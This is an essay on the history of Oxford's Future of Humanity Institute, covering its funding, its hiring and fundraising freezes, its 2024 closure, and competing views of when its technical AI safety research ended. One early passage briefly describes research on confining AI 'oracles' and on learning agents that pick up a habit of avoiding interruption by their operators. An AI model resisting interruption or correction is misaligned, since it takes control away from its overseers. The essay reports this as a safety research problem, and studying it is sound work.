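# When the Future of Humanity Institute's technical AI safety research ended: the 2020 hiring freeze or the 2024 closure

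## The institute, its technical research and its last four years

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially events that could end them, and were among the first academics to work on AI safety, the problem of keeping highly capable AI from doing serious harm. By the time it closed, the faculty had restricted the institute's hiring and fundraising for more than three years, and several of the people who did its technical work on AI had already left. It is therefore debatable when that work ended.

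### Why it sat in a philosophy faculty

The institute's founding money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. Bostrom, who already held a postdoctoral fellowship in the Faculty of Philosophy, made the case to the development office for research on the far future. He got enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024).

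Philosophy was a reasonable fit at first. FHI's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI ran it with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, whose offices it shared. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked at FHI from January 2006 to the end, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls a staff of three salaried researchers besides the director, who sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills.

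Around 2010 the institute began winding down its work on enhancement and turned to AI and catastrophic risk, but it stayed in the same faculty. By the end, Ough writes, FHI was larger than that faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg says this arrangement made it nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose home discipline belonged to another faculty.

### What "technical" means

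Technical AI safety research is the study of how to build, train or test an AI system so that it behaves as its designers intend. A typical product is a proof about a class of learning algorithms, or a test that a model can fail. AI governance concerns what companies, regulators and states should do about AI. AI ethics includes whether an AI system could deserve moral consideration, and AI forecasting tries to estimate when particular capabilities will arrive. FHI worked in all four areas, and its technical work followed roughly six lines.

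- Stuart Armstrong looked for ways to confine an AI system or redirect it. With Sandberg and Bostrom he analysed an "oracle", a system that can only answer questions (2012). With Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind he worked out when a learning agent will pick up no habit of avoiding interruption by its human operators (2016).
- Owain Evans worked on inferring human values from behaviour. People plan badly and give in to impulse, so a system that reads every action as a preference will infer the wrong preferences. Evans and his co-authors built explicit models of biased and short-sighted planners to correct for this.
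- Evans later turned to truthful language models. He helped create TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of some common misconception, which measures how often a model repeats the mistake.
- Ryan Carey, with collaborators at DeepMind, drew an AI system's decision problem as a causal diagram, with arrows for what influences what. From the shape of the diagram they derived which parts of its surroundings the system has an incentive to control.
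- Michael Cohen studied cautious learning agents. Such an agent considers every model of the world that still fits its data well enough, plans for the worst of them, and hands over to a human mentor when that worst case looks too poor.
- Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, and need not be a single agent with goals of its own.

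Drexler's is the doubtful entry on the list, because he offered an argument about how AI might be organised, without an algorithm or experiment. FHI itself used the term even more broadly. Its farewell page lists eight key papers under "AI Safety", including two surveys of experts on when advanced AI will arrive and Bostrom's philosophical essay on what a superintelligent system would want. By the definition above, these three are forecasting and philosophy, even if the technical researchers relied on them.

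### From two technical hires to forty staff

AI became a main subject at FHI more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). While he was writing it, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. FHI staff began to publish at AI conferences, partly because practitioners doubted that the subject had any real science in it.

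Larger grants followed the book. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit distributing a donation from Elon Musk. The main backer after that was Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away their money. Its first assessment of the whole institute, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), put FHI's annual spending at about £1 million. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, valued FHI's technical collaboration with DeepMind. But he and his colleagues thought its command of machine learning "somewhat limited" and worried that junior researchers got little attention from senior staff. They hoped that recent hires with a machine-learning background would help. Three years before the hiring freeze, then, even a sympathetic funder still considered FHI's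 technical group weak.

The next year, the Oxford Martin School (2018) announced a donation of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the faculty's history, with £6 million up front and further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. Technical AI safety was one of the stated purposes, but the largest portions went to a training programme for early-career researchers, biosecurity and AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Part of the money was conditional on successful hiring, which suited the institute while it was growing but would become a problem if it could not recruit.

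| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin 21st Century School | £1.3m | Core funding |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School (the same school, renamed) | £1.2m | Impacts of future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurer | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI safety |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | Reserves and junior staff |
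| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy, training |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $0.9m | Posts for DPhil students (Oxford's PhD) |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1.6m | Research Scholars Programme |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3.1m | Early-career programmes |

Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI total about $20 million. The last line of the table is a little surprising, because the freeze on fundraising had begun by 2021.

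FHI used the 2018 money to launch the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two-year posts, and began funding DPhil students the same year. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic, not counting interns and visitors. Sandberg reproduces a floor plan from October 2019, the point of "maximal density", and remembers desks in every conceivable space. Most of these people did not work on technical AI safety. The governance team became the largest in the institute, and others worked on biosecurity and ethics. Total headcount is therefore a crude guide to the health of FHI's technical research, both when the institute was growing and when it was shrinking.

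### Before and after the freeze

Relations with the faculty were bad before 2020. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his 2025 book on people who work on catastrophic risk, Ough reports that several former staff told him relations worsened after Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018. He adds that in 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document. Many staff named administrative obstruction, and the threats they suggested included a hiring freeze.

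Both sides had complaints. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty criticised FHI staff for travelling without risk assessments and for using Gmail. It also ended up paying the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, saw a more fundamental difference. He told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

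In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg gives only the year, and Ough places the hiring freeze late in it.

During the pandemic FHI left its cramped offices in central Oxford, and in 2021 it moved to Trajan House, a building on the edge of the city that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and related charities. Effective altruism is a movement, which FHI's Toby Ord helped to found, that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The governance team left the university in the same year and became a separate organisation. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. In his letter to Bostrom he praised the director's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty,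 though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom estimates that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

In the summer of 2022, new funding briefly seemed likely. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give huge sums to causes concerned with the long-run future, and FHI staff were among those who flew to the Bahamas, where he was based. FTX collapsed that autumn, and the fraud behind it discredited Bankman-Fried's allies in effective altruism, and FHI with them. By then the institute was holding fewer seminars. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it felt like "a slow death".

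On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter an apology by Bostrom for a 1996 email. Bostrom had sent it at age 23 to a mailing list of transhumanists, people who hope to improve human biology radically. In it he asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people and spelled out a racial slur. Émile P. Torres, a critic of the movement around FHI, had found the email, but Bostrom published it first. He repudiated it as disgusting, but some of his own staff also disapproved of the apology.

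The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any FHI business. Staff who asked about the institute's status got no answer, because the university regarded that as a matter for the director. The university cleared him in August 2023, and he returned to his duties. Its representative wrote that the university did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. By then FHI had gone about seven months without a working director, when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

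Senior staff looked for a solution in these years. They considered having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom kept charge of the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. None of these efforts succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and told him he would have to return his computer. The institute formally closed on 16 April.

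### Oxford's explanation, and who tells the story

Oxford has explained very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell, in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, that the university had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, and thanked its researchers for an important contribution. The philosophy blog Daily Nous obtained a slightly longer version, which a commenter copied into an online discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university answered with a paragraph about regularly considering "the best structures" for its research. Timpson declined to comment.

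The only specific reason on record comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational bandwidth to manage FHI. He said that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted this account. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before Torres found it. It is harder to rule out, on the university's word alone, that the email made the closure more likely.

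Nearly everything else that is public about these years comes from people who worked at FHI. Sandberg warns that his history will be neither unbiased nor complete. Ough relied heavily on former staff, and every one he spoke to believed that the faculty meant the freeze to stifle their work. The faculty has stayed silent, so this belief about its motive comes from only one side of the dispute. The dates are more reliable, because the insiders broadly agree on them and Oxford has not disputed them.

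The insiders are easier to believe when they criticise themselves. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, and in a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he compares the institute to a reef fish that "grew too big for its hole". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that in his time the institute repeatedly suffered badly for being uncooperative. The faculty's rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute, another young centre with big-picture interests but a more conventional academic style, was still running in the same faculty when FHI closed.

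## Four views of when the technical work ended

People who agree on every date in FHI's last years can still disagree about when its technical work ended, because they may mean the end of the research group, of a line of research, or of the supply of new researchers. The group is several technical researchers who share an employer and a building and argue over each other's ideas. A line of research is continuing work on one problem by one person or a few. It can outlast the group, because a researcher who changes jobs can keep working on the same problem. New researchers came to FHI through junior posts, the Research Scholars Programme and funding for DPhil students, and that supply can stop while everyone already in post continues working.

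Almost everyone who has commented on the end of FHI was talking about the whole institute. Applying their comments to its technical research requires an inference, which is a large one for some of the views below.

### The freeze ended it

Sandberg states this view most plainly, writing that the freeze "led to the eventual loss of lead researchers" and especially of the junior ones, and that these departures "severely reduced the Institute". FHI employed people on short contracts, so it could lose them without the faculty dismissing anyone. Ough summarizes the freeze as no new staff and no new research scholars, so new researchers stopped arriving before the existing ones left.

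The rest of the decline took about two years. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022. By then, according to Ough, FHI had no more staff than when she arrived in 2017. The faculty sent an administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Senior staff came into the office less often. In the same year, Sandberg recalls, FHI lost the ability to update its website. Singh called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts", and Hammond also spoke of a slow death. In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, one commenter wrote that FHI was "already dead for a bit" before it officially closed.

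People who think the technical work ended with the 2020 hiring freeze can accept that FHI formally existed until 2024. They argue that it had already lost the reason to have a group at all, which was the steady arrival of people with new problems and colleagues to try them on. Hammond's testimony deserves more weight than most here because he worked on AI himself and was still at FHI at the end.

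The fall in headcount is weaker evidence that technical work had ended than it looks. The governance team's departure in 2021 would explain a good part of the fall, even if no technical researcher left. FHI also had about as many people in 2017 as in 2022, and it was growing in 2017. In 2022, however, it could rarely replace anyone who left.

Sandberg's phrase "led to" could also mean either that researchers resigned because the institute was visibly failing or that they left when they would have anyway and nobody replaced them. He does not name the lead researchers he has in mind or say how many of them did technical work.

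### The closure ended it

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the technical work lasted until April 2024, but the record supports that view better than the lack of published arguments suggests.

A hiring freeze does not stop existing staff from working. TruthfulQA, which Evans created with two research scholars, came out in 2021, after the freeze had begun. Drexler stayed until the end, according to Ough, and Hammond still had a desk in March 2024. An Oxford DPhil usually takes three or four years, so a student who started in autumn 2020 on that year's Open Philanthropy grant would have been finishing at about the time FHI closed. The institute also started new projects. Those Sandberg lists from its final years include a programme on the ethics and policy of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be sentient, and a 2023 workshop on copying the brain's structure into software.

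The freeze might also have been lifted. Ough reports that FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, and Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for early-career programmes would have made little sense if the funder had expected those programmes never to recruit again. FHI was not immediately short of money either. An anonymous commenter on Sandberg's report estimated that it had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, because so much of the 2018 grant was unspent. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, though staff told Ough that the request was badly received. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* recalls being consulted, some time before the row over Bostrom's email, for a review of FHI's position within Oxford and its options.

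The people who did all this seem to have thought the outcome was still open. Hammond's other description of the period, a "weird limbo", fits that better than "slow death". On this view, only the faculty's decision on contracts in late 2023 settled the outcome. Until then, a technical researcher could at least hope for another contract at FHI.

Some insiders were less hopeful. Bostrom told Ough that he had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out", and that the closure was a relief. By April 2024 his website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. A commenter on Sandberg's report found that the company had been registered since August 2023, months before the decision on contracts, and had a director who had worked at FHI or its neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute. Setting up the company may only have been a precaution, but it suggests that the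 decision was not a complete surprise.

A more serious problem is that much of the late activity was not technical. Sandberg cites work from as late as 2023, including a paper on how to judge whether an AI system is conscious. But in his chapter on AI risk and alignment, the newest technical work he describes is Drexler's, from 2019. His selection is incomplete, since it omits TruthfulQA. Even so, it would be strange for him to describe nothing newer if a thriving technical group had been at work until 2024. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that some technical researchers were still at FHI when it closed.

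### It moved and did not end

Bostrom wrote on his website that the kind of work FHI was set up to do now has a much broader base of support, and that the institute "has basically served out its purpose". He evidently wrote this before the closure rather than as a consolation afterwards, because the closing date follows as an update in the text that a commenter copied into the discussion of Sandberg's report. Still, he was losing a long dispute with his faculty, which gave him an obvious reason to feel that the job was finished anyway, and in his next sentence he complains that the local bureaucracy had become increasingly stifling.

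Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, made a similar point in the discussion of Sandberg's report. He wrote that "dozens of excellent organizations" and thousands of people now carry on FHI's work, and that its mission is safe. Earlier, he added, FHI was mostly alone, and the whole effort might have died with it. Toby Ord said much the same in his eulogy at an Oxford pub, at a gathering that staff call FHI's wake. According to Ough, Ord said that the institute had far outlasted its original three years of funding and that its offspring were alive and well. He concluded that perhaps nothing would replace that particular kind of organisation, but maybe that was okay.

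Sandberg explains this attitude by comparing FHI to a greenhouse. The institute took up a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted able people to it, then left it to others and moved on to the next. It had already wound down its work on human enhancement once the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and passed its research on insurance risk to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

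Technical AI safety was arguably ready for the same treatment by 2020. AI conferences accepted papers on it, and companies employed people to do it. Jan Leike spent time at FHI and later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its output. Ough notes that every major language model uses this method, and that Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. If FHI's aim was to start fields, it succeeded with technical AI safety, which could continue without it.

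Sandberg seems unsure whether FHI's time was up. In the final report he takes comfort that it "did not live past its time", but in his personal reflections he writes that it closed before its time. The two statements are strictly compatible, since an institute that shut too early can't also have shut too late, but someone who thinks it shut too early should also think that something was lost.

The comparison of FHI to a greenhouse, where subjects grow until they are ready to move elsewhere, poorly describes what happened after 2020. Sandberg writes that the governance team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions". These restrictions were the team's largest obstacle, and they determined when it left, rather than the maturity of its subject. The freeze also made it hard to hire anyone for the next topic.

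These statements also do not show that the technical work continued. The clearest successor to FHI is the governance team's new organisation, and most of the others that Ough names are movements, such as effective altruism. Their success is not evidence that anyone continued Armstrong's work on interruptible agents or Cohen's on cautious ones. Some of the dozens of organisations Flynn mentions may have done so, but he does not list them. The only way to test this view for the technical work is to check each line of research separately.

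Oxford's account is that the work moved to other parts of the university. Within four months of the closure, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy. According to Ough, the lab had entirely new staff and paid far more attention to classical philosophy. On that description, it was hardly a continuation of FHI's technical research.

### The causes are older than 2020

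In the discussion of Sandberg's report, someone asked whether Oxford had closed FHI out of jealousy, fear for its reputation or "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, applied the last phrase to Bostrom and thought his poor handling of the relationship was probably the biggest cause of what happened. He added that the breakdown was not one-sided and that FHI could certainly have fixed it in the early years, but that by the time of the freeze there may have been too much animosity on both sides. He also disliked FHI's habit of praising administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing what made those hours necessary. Flynn, who defends those administrators as heroes, confirms that Singh worked days of 21 or 22 hours and warns others not to copy her.

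If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the freeze was as much a result of FHI's troubles as a cause of them. On his account, FHI neglected its relationship with its host for a decade, and this led to both the freeze and the closure. The 2020 and 2024 dates would then both mark late effects of the same problem.

Bostrom blames the faculty, but he too puts the turning point early. He told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were throwing "sand into the gears". The staff's 2019 list of threats also suggests an early turning point. The commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* who was consulted about FHI's options says relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the row over the email, but this does not show how bad they were before 2020.

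Ó hÉigeartaigh is a critic with first-hand knowledge, but not of the period that matters most, because he left to run a sister centre in Cambridge years before the freeze. He himself uses the word "predict" for his judgement about the outcome. FHI also did most of its growing during the years of neglect, and all six of its technical lines began then, which is evidence against the view that bad relations were enough to finish it. Bad relations may explain why the faculty imposed a freeze, but they do not show that the technical researchers would have left without one.

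For that, the view needs a second long-standing cause, competition from AI companies, which were recruiting safety researchers well before 2020. None of the former staff who have written about the closure blames it on the companies, but other evidence gives this explanation some support. FHI had to fit new recruits into Oxford's pay structure, however much money it had, and Open Philanthropy doubted the technical group's command of machine learning as early as 2017. A small group with those handicaps could have lost its best people even if the faculty had been fully supportive.

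### Where the views agree and where they part

Several of these people hold more than one of the views, without contradiction. Flynn thinks that FHI's work is safe elsewhere, but he also wrote of the institute itself, in the discussion of Sandberg's report, that "FHI died because Oxford killed it", and that the death took years. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of staff, admits that FHI neglected university politics, and is proud of the fields that became independent of it.

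FHI mostly stopped taking on new researchers in late 2020, apart from the exceptions it negotiated, and people who hold any of the four views can accept this. They might still disagree about whether other organisations made up for the loss.

The end of the group is harder to date because the group shrank for years, though it was certainly gone by 16 April 2024. The date depends partly on what counts as the end, so someone who says 2022 and someone who says 2024 may agree on the facts. Readers can, however, check whether each line of research continued after its researcher left. Only the view that the work moved includes a definite claim about this, and people who blame the freeze or the closure for the end of the group can accept that claim.

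Ough reports that Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and any one of them would have been enough. This offers another way to reconcile the views. If Ord was right, lifting the freeze would not have saved the institute. But he was speaking of the institute, and some of its technical researchers had left before it closed, so their departures need a separate explanation.

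That leaves four questions on which the views really do part.

1. Did the freeze drive technical researchers out, or did it only stop FHI from replacing them? High turnover was normal there. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. If people left at the usual rate after 2020, the freeze ended the group by attrition. If they left faster, or gave the freeze as their reason, it did more than that.
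2. Did the lines continue? A line continued if the same person, or a close collaborator, kept publishing on the same problem from somewhere else. A former FHI researcher with a good job in AI safety is not enough, because the job may be on a different problem.
3. Would the researchers have left anyway? This is the hardest to answer, since nobody can rerun 2020 without the freeze. The nearest substitute is a comparison centre, a similar group whose university went on letting it hire. If its technical staff left for companies and non-profits at the same rate, the freeze explains much less than FHI's former staff believe.
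4. Did leaving Oxford cost the work anything? A line can continue and still suffer, for instance if the researcher no longer has students or can't publish freely. It can also gain. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI, had an offer of philanthropic money to expand his COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. He told Ough that the expansion never happened, because the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would have paid for outside software engineers. Technical AI safety needs software engineers too.

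## How a hiring freeze shrinks an institute built on short contracts

FHI hired people for two or three years at a time, so it had to keep recruiting to stay the same size. The departures after 2020 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have left anyway, which depends on what Oxford stopped FHI from doing and when.

### The pandemic freeze and FHI's own

Oxford froze recruitment across the university in 2020, so it is less clear what Sandberg means when he dates FHI's freeze to that year. For an initial twelve months from 21 April, a month into Britain's first lockdown, the university stopped recruiting to posts that it funded itself. Louise Richardson, the vice-chancellor, warned staff that even this might not be enough, according to BBC News' *Coronavirus*. If FHI's freeze was only part of the university's, it isn't evidence about FHI's relations with the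 faculty.

The rules make that unlikely. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) exempted posts in grades 1 to 10 that were fully funded by external grants, and Cherwell reported the same exemption for research posts. Most of FHI's junior researchers should have qualified. FHI's advert for a two-year post, *Senior Research Scholar*, listed it at grade 7, with a salary of £32,236 to £36,609. Under the rules, the department could decide whether to fill an externally funded research post at that level, and only had to examine the costs more closely.

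The guidance does not define an external grant, so it is unclear whether the exemption covered posts funded by FHI's largest award. The Oxford Martin School had announced that award as a donation, which a university might treat as its own money once received. Even if the freeze did cover a research post, Oxford could still approve it, and full external funding was one of the grounds for doing so. The guidance is also inconsistent about administrators. Its main text exempts them on the same terms as researchers, but its summary table lists externally funded administrative posts as needing approval from the division or a central panel. The pandemic rules may therefore have made it harder for FHI to hire operations staff, who were already overworked.

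A former FHI researcher who writes online as jtm argued with another commenter, who said that the whole university had stopped hiring and that this was normal. jtm replied that FHI had its own freeze, and that the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty and offices, had kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. The other commenter thought the Global Priorities Institute bypassed the department with help from an outside foundation, but jtm believed that most or all of its staff were university employees.

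By jtm's account, most of this came from conversations with colleagues and a few emails from the university, but the dates are more certain. In late 2020, jtm received a job offer, and in January 2021 the Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new group but could not. These dates agree with Ough's, so FHI's hiring freeze began around the end of 2020, about eight months after the pandemic freeze.

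jtm did not start work until October 2021, and was probably among the last people to join. A newcomer in 2021 is therefore no proof that the faculty had relaxed the freeze, because the offer could have come before it. Ough does not name anyone hired under the exceptions that FHI negotiated. Nor does Sandberg, although he mentions that Robert Long led the late programme on digital minds. He does not give the date of Long's appointment. Nobody has published a count of the exceptions or said whether any went to technical researchers.

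### Who imposed it, and why

Sandberg writes that the faculty imposed the freeze, while Ough and jtm attribute it to the university. Sandberg is probably right about who made the decision. FHI's adverts placed its posts in the Faculty of Philosophy, and under the pandemic rules a department could decide on externally funded research posts by itself. The faculty could therefore have stopped most of FHI's hiring, though the university may well have supported the decision.

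According to a Daily Nous article reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the faculty's reasons "have not been made public". Several explanations have circulated, some better than others.

The faculty may have been unable to cope with the amount of hiring FHI needed. Sandberg mentions its "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring" as a problem before the freeze, and FHI's short contracts would have made it worse. With 40 people on contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 contracts run out every year. Since FHI offered extensions to only about 30% of people, it would have had to recruit between 9 and 14 new people a year to stay at 40, each with an advert, a selection panel and a contract. Bostrom told Ough, in caricature, that the faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and then appointing a successor 40 years later.

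FHI had also grown mainly in the posts that need refilling soonest. It planned to put £1 million of its 2017 Open Philanthropy grant into reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. The Research Scholars Programme followed a year later. Hiring was slow even before the freeze. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough, for his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), that FHI had once lost a new hire because of the faculty's delays.

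Overstretched administrators would be a good reason for a queue or an annual limit on hiring, but a less convincing one for a ban that lasted for years, especially when donors were willing to pay for more administrators. A ban on fundraising is even harder to explain this way, although new grants also bring paperwork.

Another explanation is that the faculty had lost patience with FHI. jtm quotes an August 2021 resignation letter in which a senior member of staff blamed an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty" for FHI's inability to hire or raise funds. In early 2022 the faculty formally reviewed FHI. The commenter arguing with jtm assumed that every department was being reviewed, but jtm was confident that the review was about FHI alone and had an email from the faculty that gave the same impression. jtm never heard the outcome.

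The arrival of a new faculty chair in 2018 fits this explanation but adds little to it. He had been in the post for about two years when the hiring freeze began, and former staff who say relations worsened under him have not described any hiring decision he made. The suggestion that Oxford was short of money and had to choose its priorities is even weaker, because FHI relied largely on philanthropic grants.

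The faculty probably froze hiring both because it struggled to process FHI's appointments and because it found the institute difficult to deal with. It may also have meant to stifle FHI's research, as former staff believe, but exasperation would have led to the same freeze.

### Money that FHI could not spend

The hiring freeze and the fundraising freeze may have begun at different times. In December 2020, FHI was still telling potential donors that it would appreciate their money. By late 2021 the university had banned it from fundraising, though it apparently had enough money to last until the new year, when it expected to resume fundraising.

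Two grants from 2021 leave it unclear when the fundraising freeze began. In April 2021, by jtm's dating, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career programmes. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists this one as going through the University of Oxford, so either the freeze had not begun by then or FHI had won an exception. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $400,000 for administration and operations, this time through the Effective Ventures Foundation, an outside charity, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*. There is no public explanation for the change, but it is what one would expect if FHI could no longer take new grants through Oxford.

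The faculty did not apply such a ban to everyone. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2021)* records a June 2021 grant of £2.4 million over four years to the Global Priorities Institute, FHI's neighbour, from the same funder and through the same university.

For at least the first year or two, FHI had money but lacked permission to hire. The best evidence is its 2018 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the maximum as £13.4 million over three years, of which the funder had committed $12.3 million (about £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of those years). The rest, roughly £4 million, was conditional on successful hiring and stayed with the funder because FHI had not hired enough people to claim it. Open Philanthropy revised the figure five times, most recently in January 2021, the same month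 the Research Scholars Programme found that it could not recruit.

Sandberg does not say how much of the money that did reach FHI went unspent. The anonymous estimate that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020 is probably too high, unless it includes a lot of money from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had committed at most about £10 million in total, and FHI had been paying salaries from that money since 2018.

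The April 2021 grant, which provided $3.1 million for early-career posts, was close to a direct test of whether a lack of money was limiting hiring. If it was, the grant should have led to some early-career hires, but the Research Scholars Programme had still not taken on anyone new when jtm wrote.

The two freezes also reinforced each other. Part of the 2018 grant depended on hiring, so the hiring freeze by itself cut FHI's income. The fundraising freeze would have begun to limit hiring as existing grants ran down, because an institute that offers a three-year contract normally needs three years of salary in hand. Lifting only one freeze in 2022 might not have helped FHI for long.

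### How fast forty people become twelve

With Sandberg's figures it is possible to estimate how quickly FHI would have shrunk through ordinary turnover. Suppose that it starts with N people on contracts of T years, that their end dates are spread evenly, and that a fraction e of them get an extension when their contract runs out. If FHI hires nobody, the number left after t years, up to the length of one contract, is

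N × (1 − (1 − e) × t/T).

If FHI has 40 people on three-year contracts, half of the contracts expire within 18 months. If 30% are extended, 14 of those 20 people leave and 6 stay, so 26 remain. After three years, every original contract has ended and 12 people are left. With two-year contracts, FHI shrinks to 12 people a year sooner.

| Time since the last hire | Three-year contracts | Two-year contracts |
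|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| 1 year | 31 | 26 |
| 18 months | 26 | 19 |
| 2 years | 21 | 12 |
| 3 years | 12 | 8 |

The last figure in the two-year column assumes that FHI again extends 30% of the contracts that come up a second time.

This calculation assumes that nobody leaves before their contract ends. FHI still loses more than two-thirds of its staff within three years, because it handles expiring contracts as it always did but no longer hires replacements.

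The assumptions are crude, and the numbers in the table could be too high or too low. Several things would make the true numbers lower. FHI reached 40 just before the pandemic, so it may already have been smaller when the hiring freeze began. People also leave before their contracts end, as jtm did, and some decline an extension.

Other factors would raise these numbers. The faculty allowed some exceptions to the freeze. Sandberg's 30% is the extension rate after a first contract, and people who had already been extended once were surely more likely to be extended again. Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and Drexler had been there for years and stayed to the end. An institute that can't replace people also has a strong reason to keep the ones it has. If FHI had extended half of its contracts instead of 30%, 30 people would have remained after 18 months on three-year contracts, instead of 26.

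This last possibility depends on whether the faculty let FHI extend contracts freely, which nobody has said. Oxford sometimes treated an extension much like a new appointment, since its pandemic rules required central approval to extend the fixed-term contracts of many staff whom the university paid from its own funds. But in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, which would have been unnecessary if it had already stopped renewing them.

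The only public figure to compare with the table is Ough's remark that by June 2022, about 18 months into the hiring freeze, FHI had as many people as in 2017. He doesn't give the number, but FHI was spending about £1 million a year in 2017, which would pay for 15 to 20 people if each cost £50,000 to £65,000 with overheads. This estimate is a guess, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

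The table gives 26 or 19 people for that date, without accounting for the governance team's exit in 2021. The team's size when it left is not public. If it had ten people, the same calculation starts from 30 and gives 20 with three-year contracts or 14 with two-year ones. FHI's probable size in June 2022 falls within that range.

Ordinary turnover and one spin-out are therefore enough to explain how small FHI had become. The estimate is too rough to rule out five or six extra resignations because of the freeze, particularly if FHI was extending more contracts than usual. But the long list of people who left after 2020 is weak evidence of an exodus, because many people would have left FHI in any three years of its existence, though before 2020 new people were also arriving.

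The freeze most clearly affected the arrival of new people. If contracts lasted three years, FHI would have needed 14 new people by June 2022 to replace those whose time had run out. If they lasted two years, it would have needed 21. Apart from a few exceptions and late starters, these replacements never came. This loss is easier to overlook than departures because nobody knows who would have applied for posts that FHI never advertised. The loss also doesn't depend on why people left.

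### The end of the Research Scholars Programme

FHI lost its youngest staff first. A programme made up entirely of two-year posts empties two years after its last intake unless it extends contracts. If the last research scholars had started by the end of 2020, their contracts would have run out by the end of 2022, more than a year before FHI closed.

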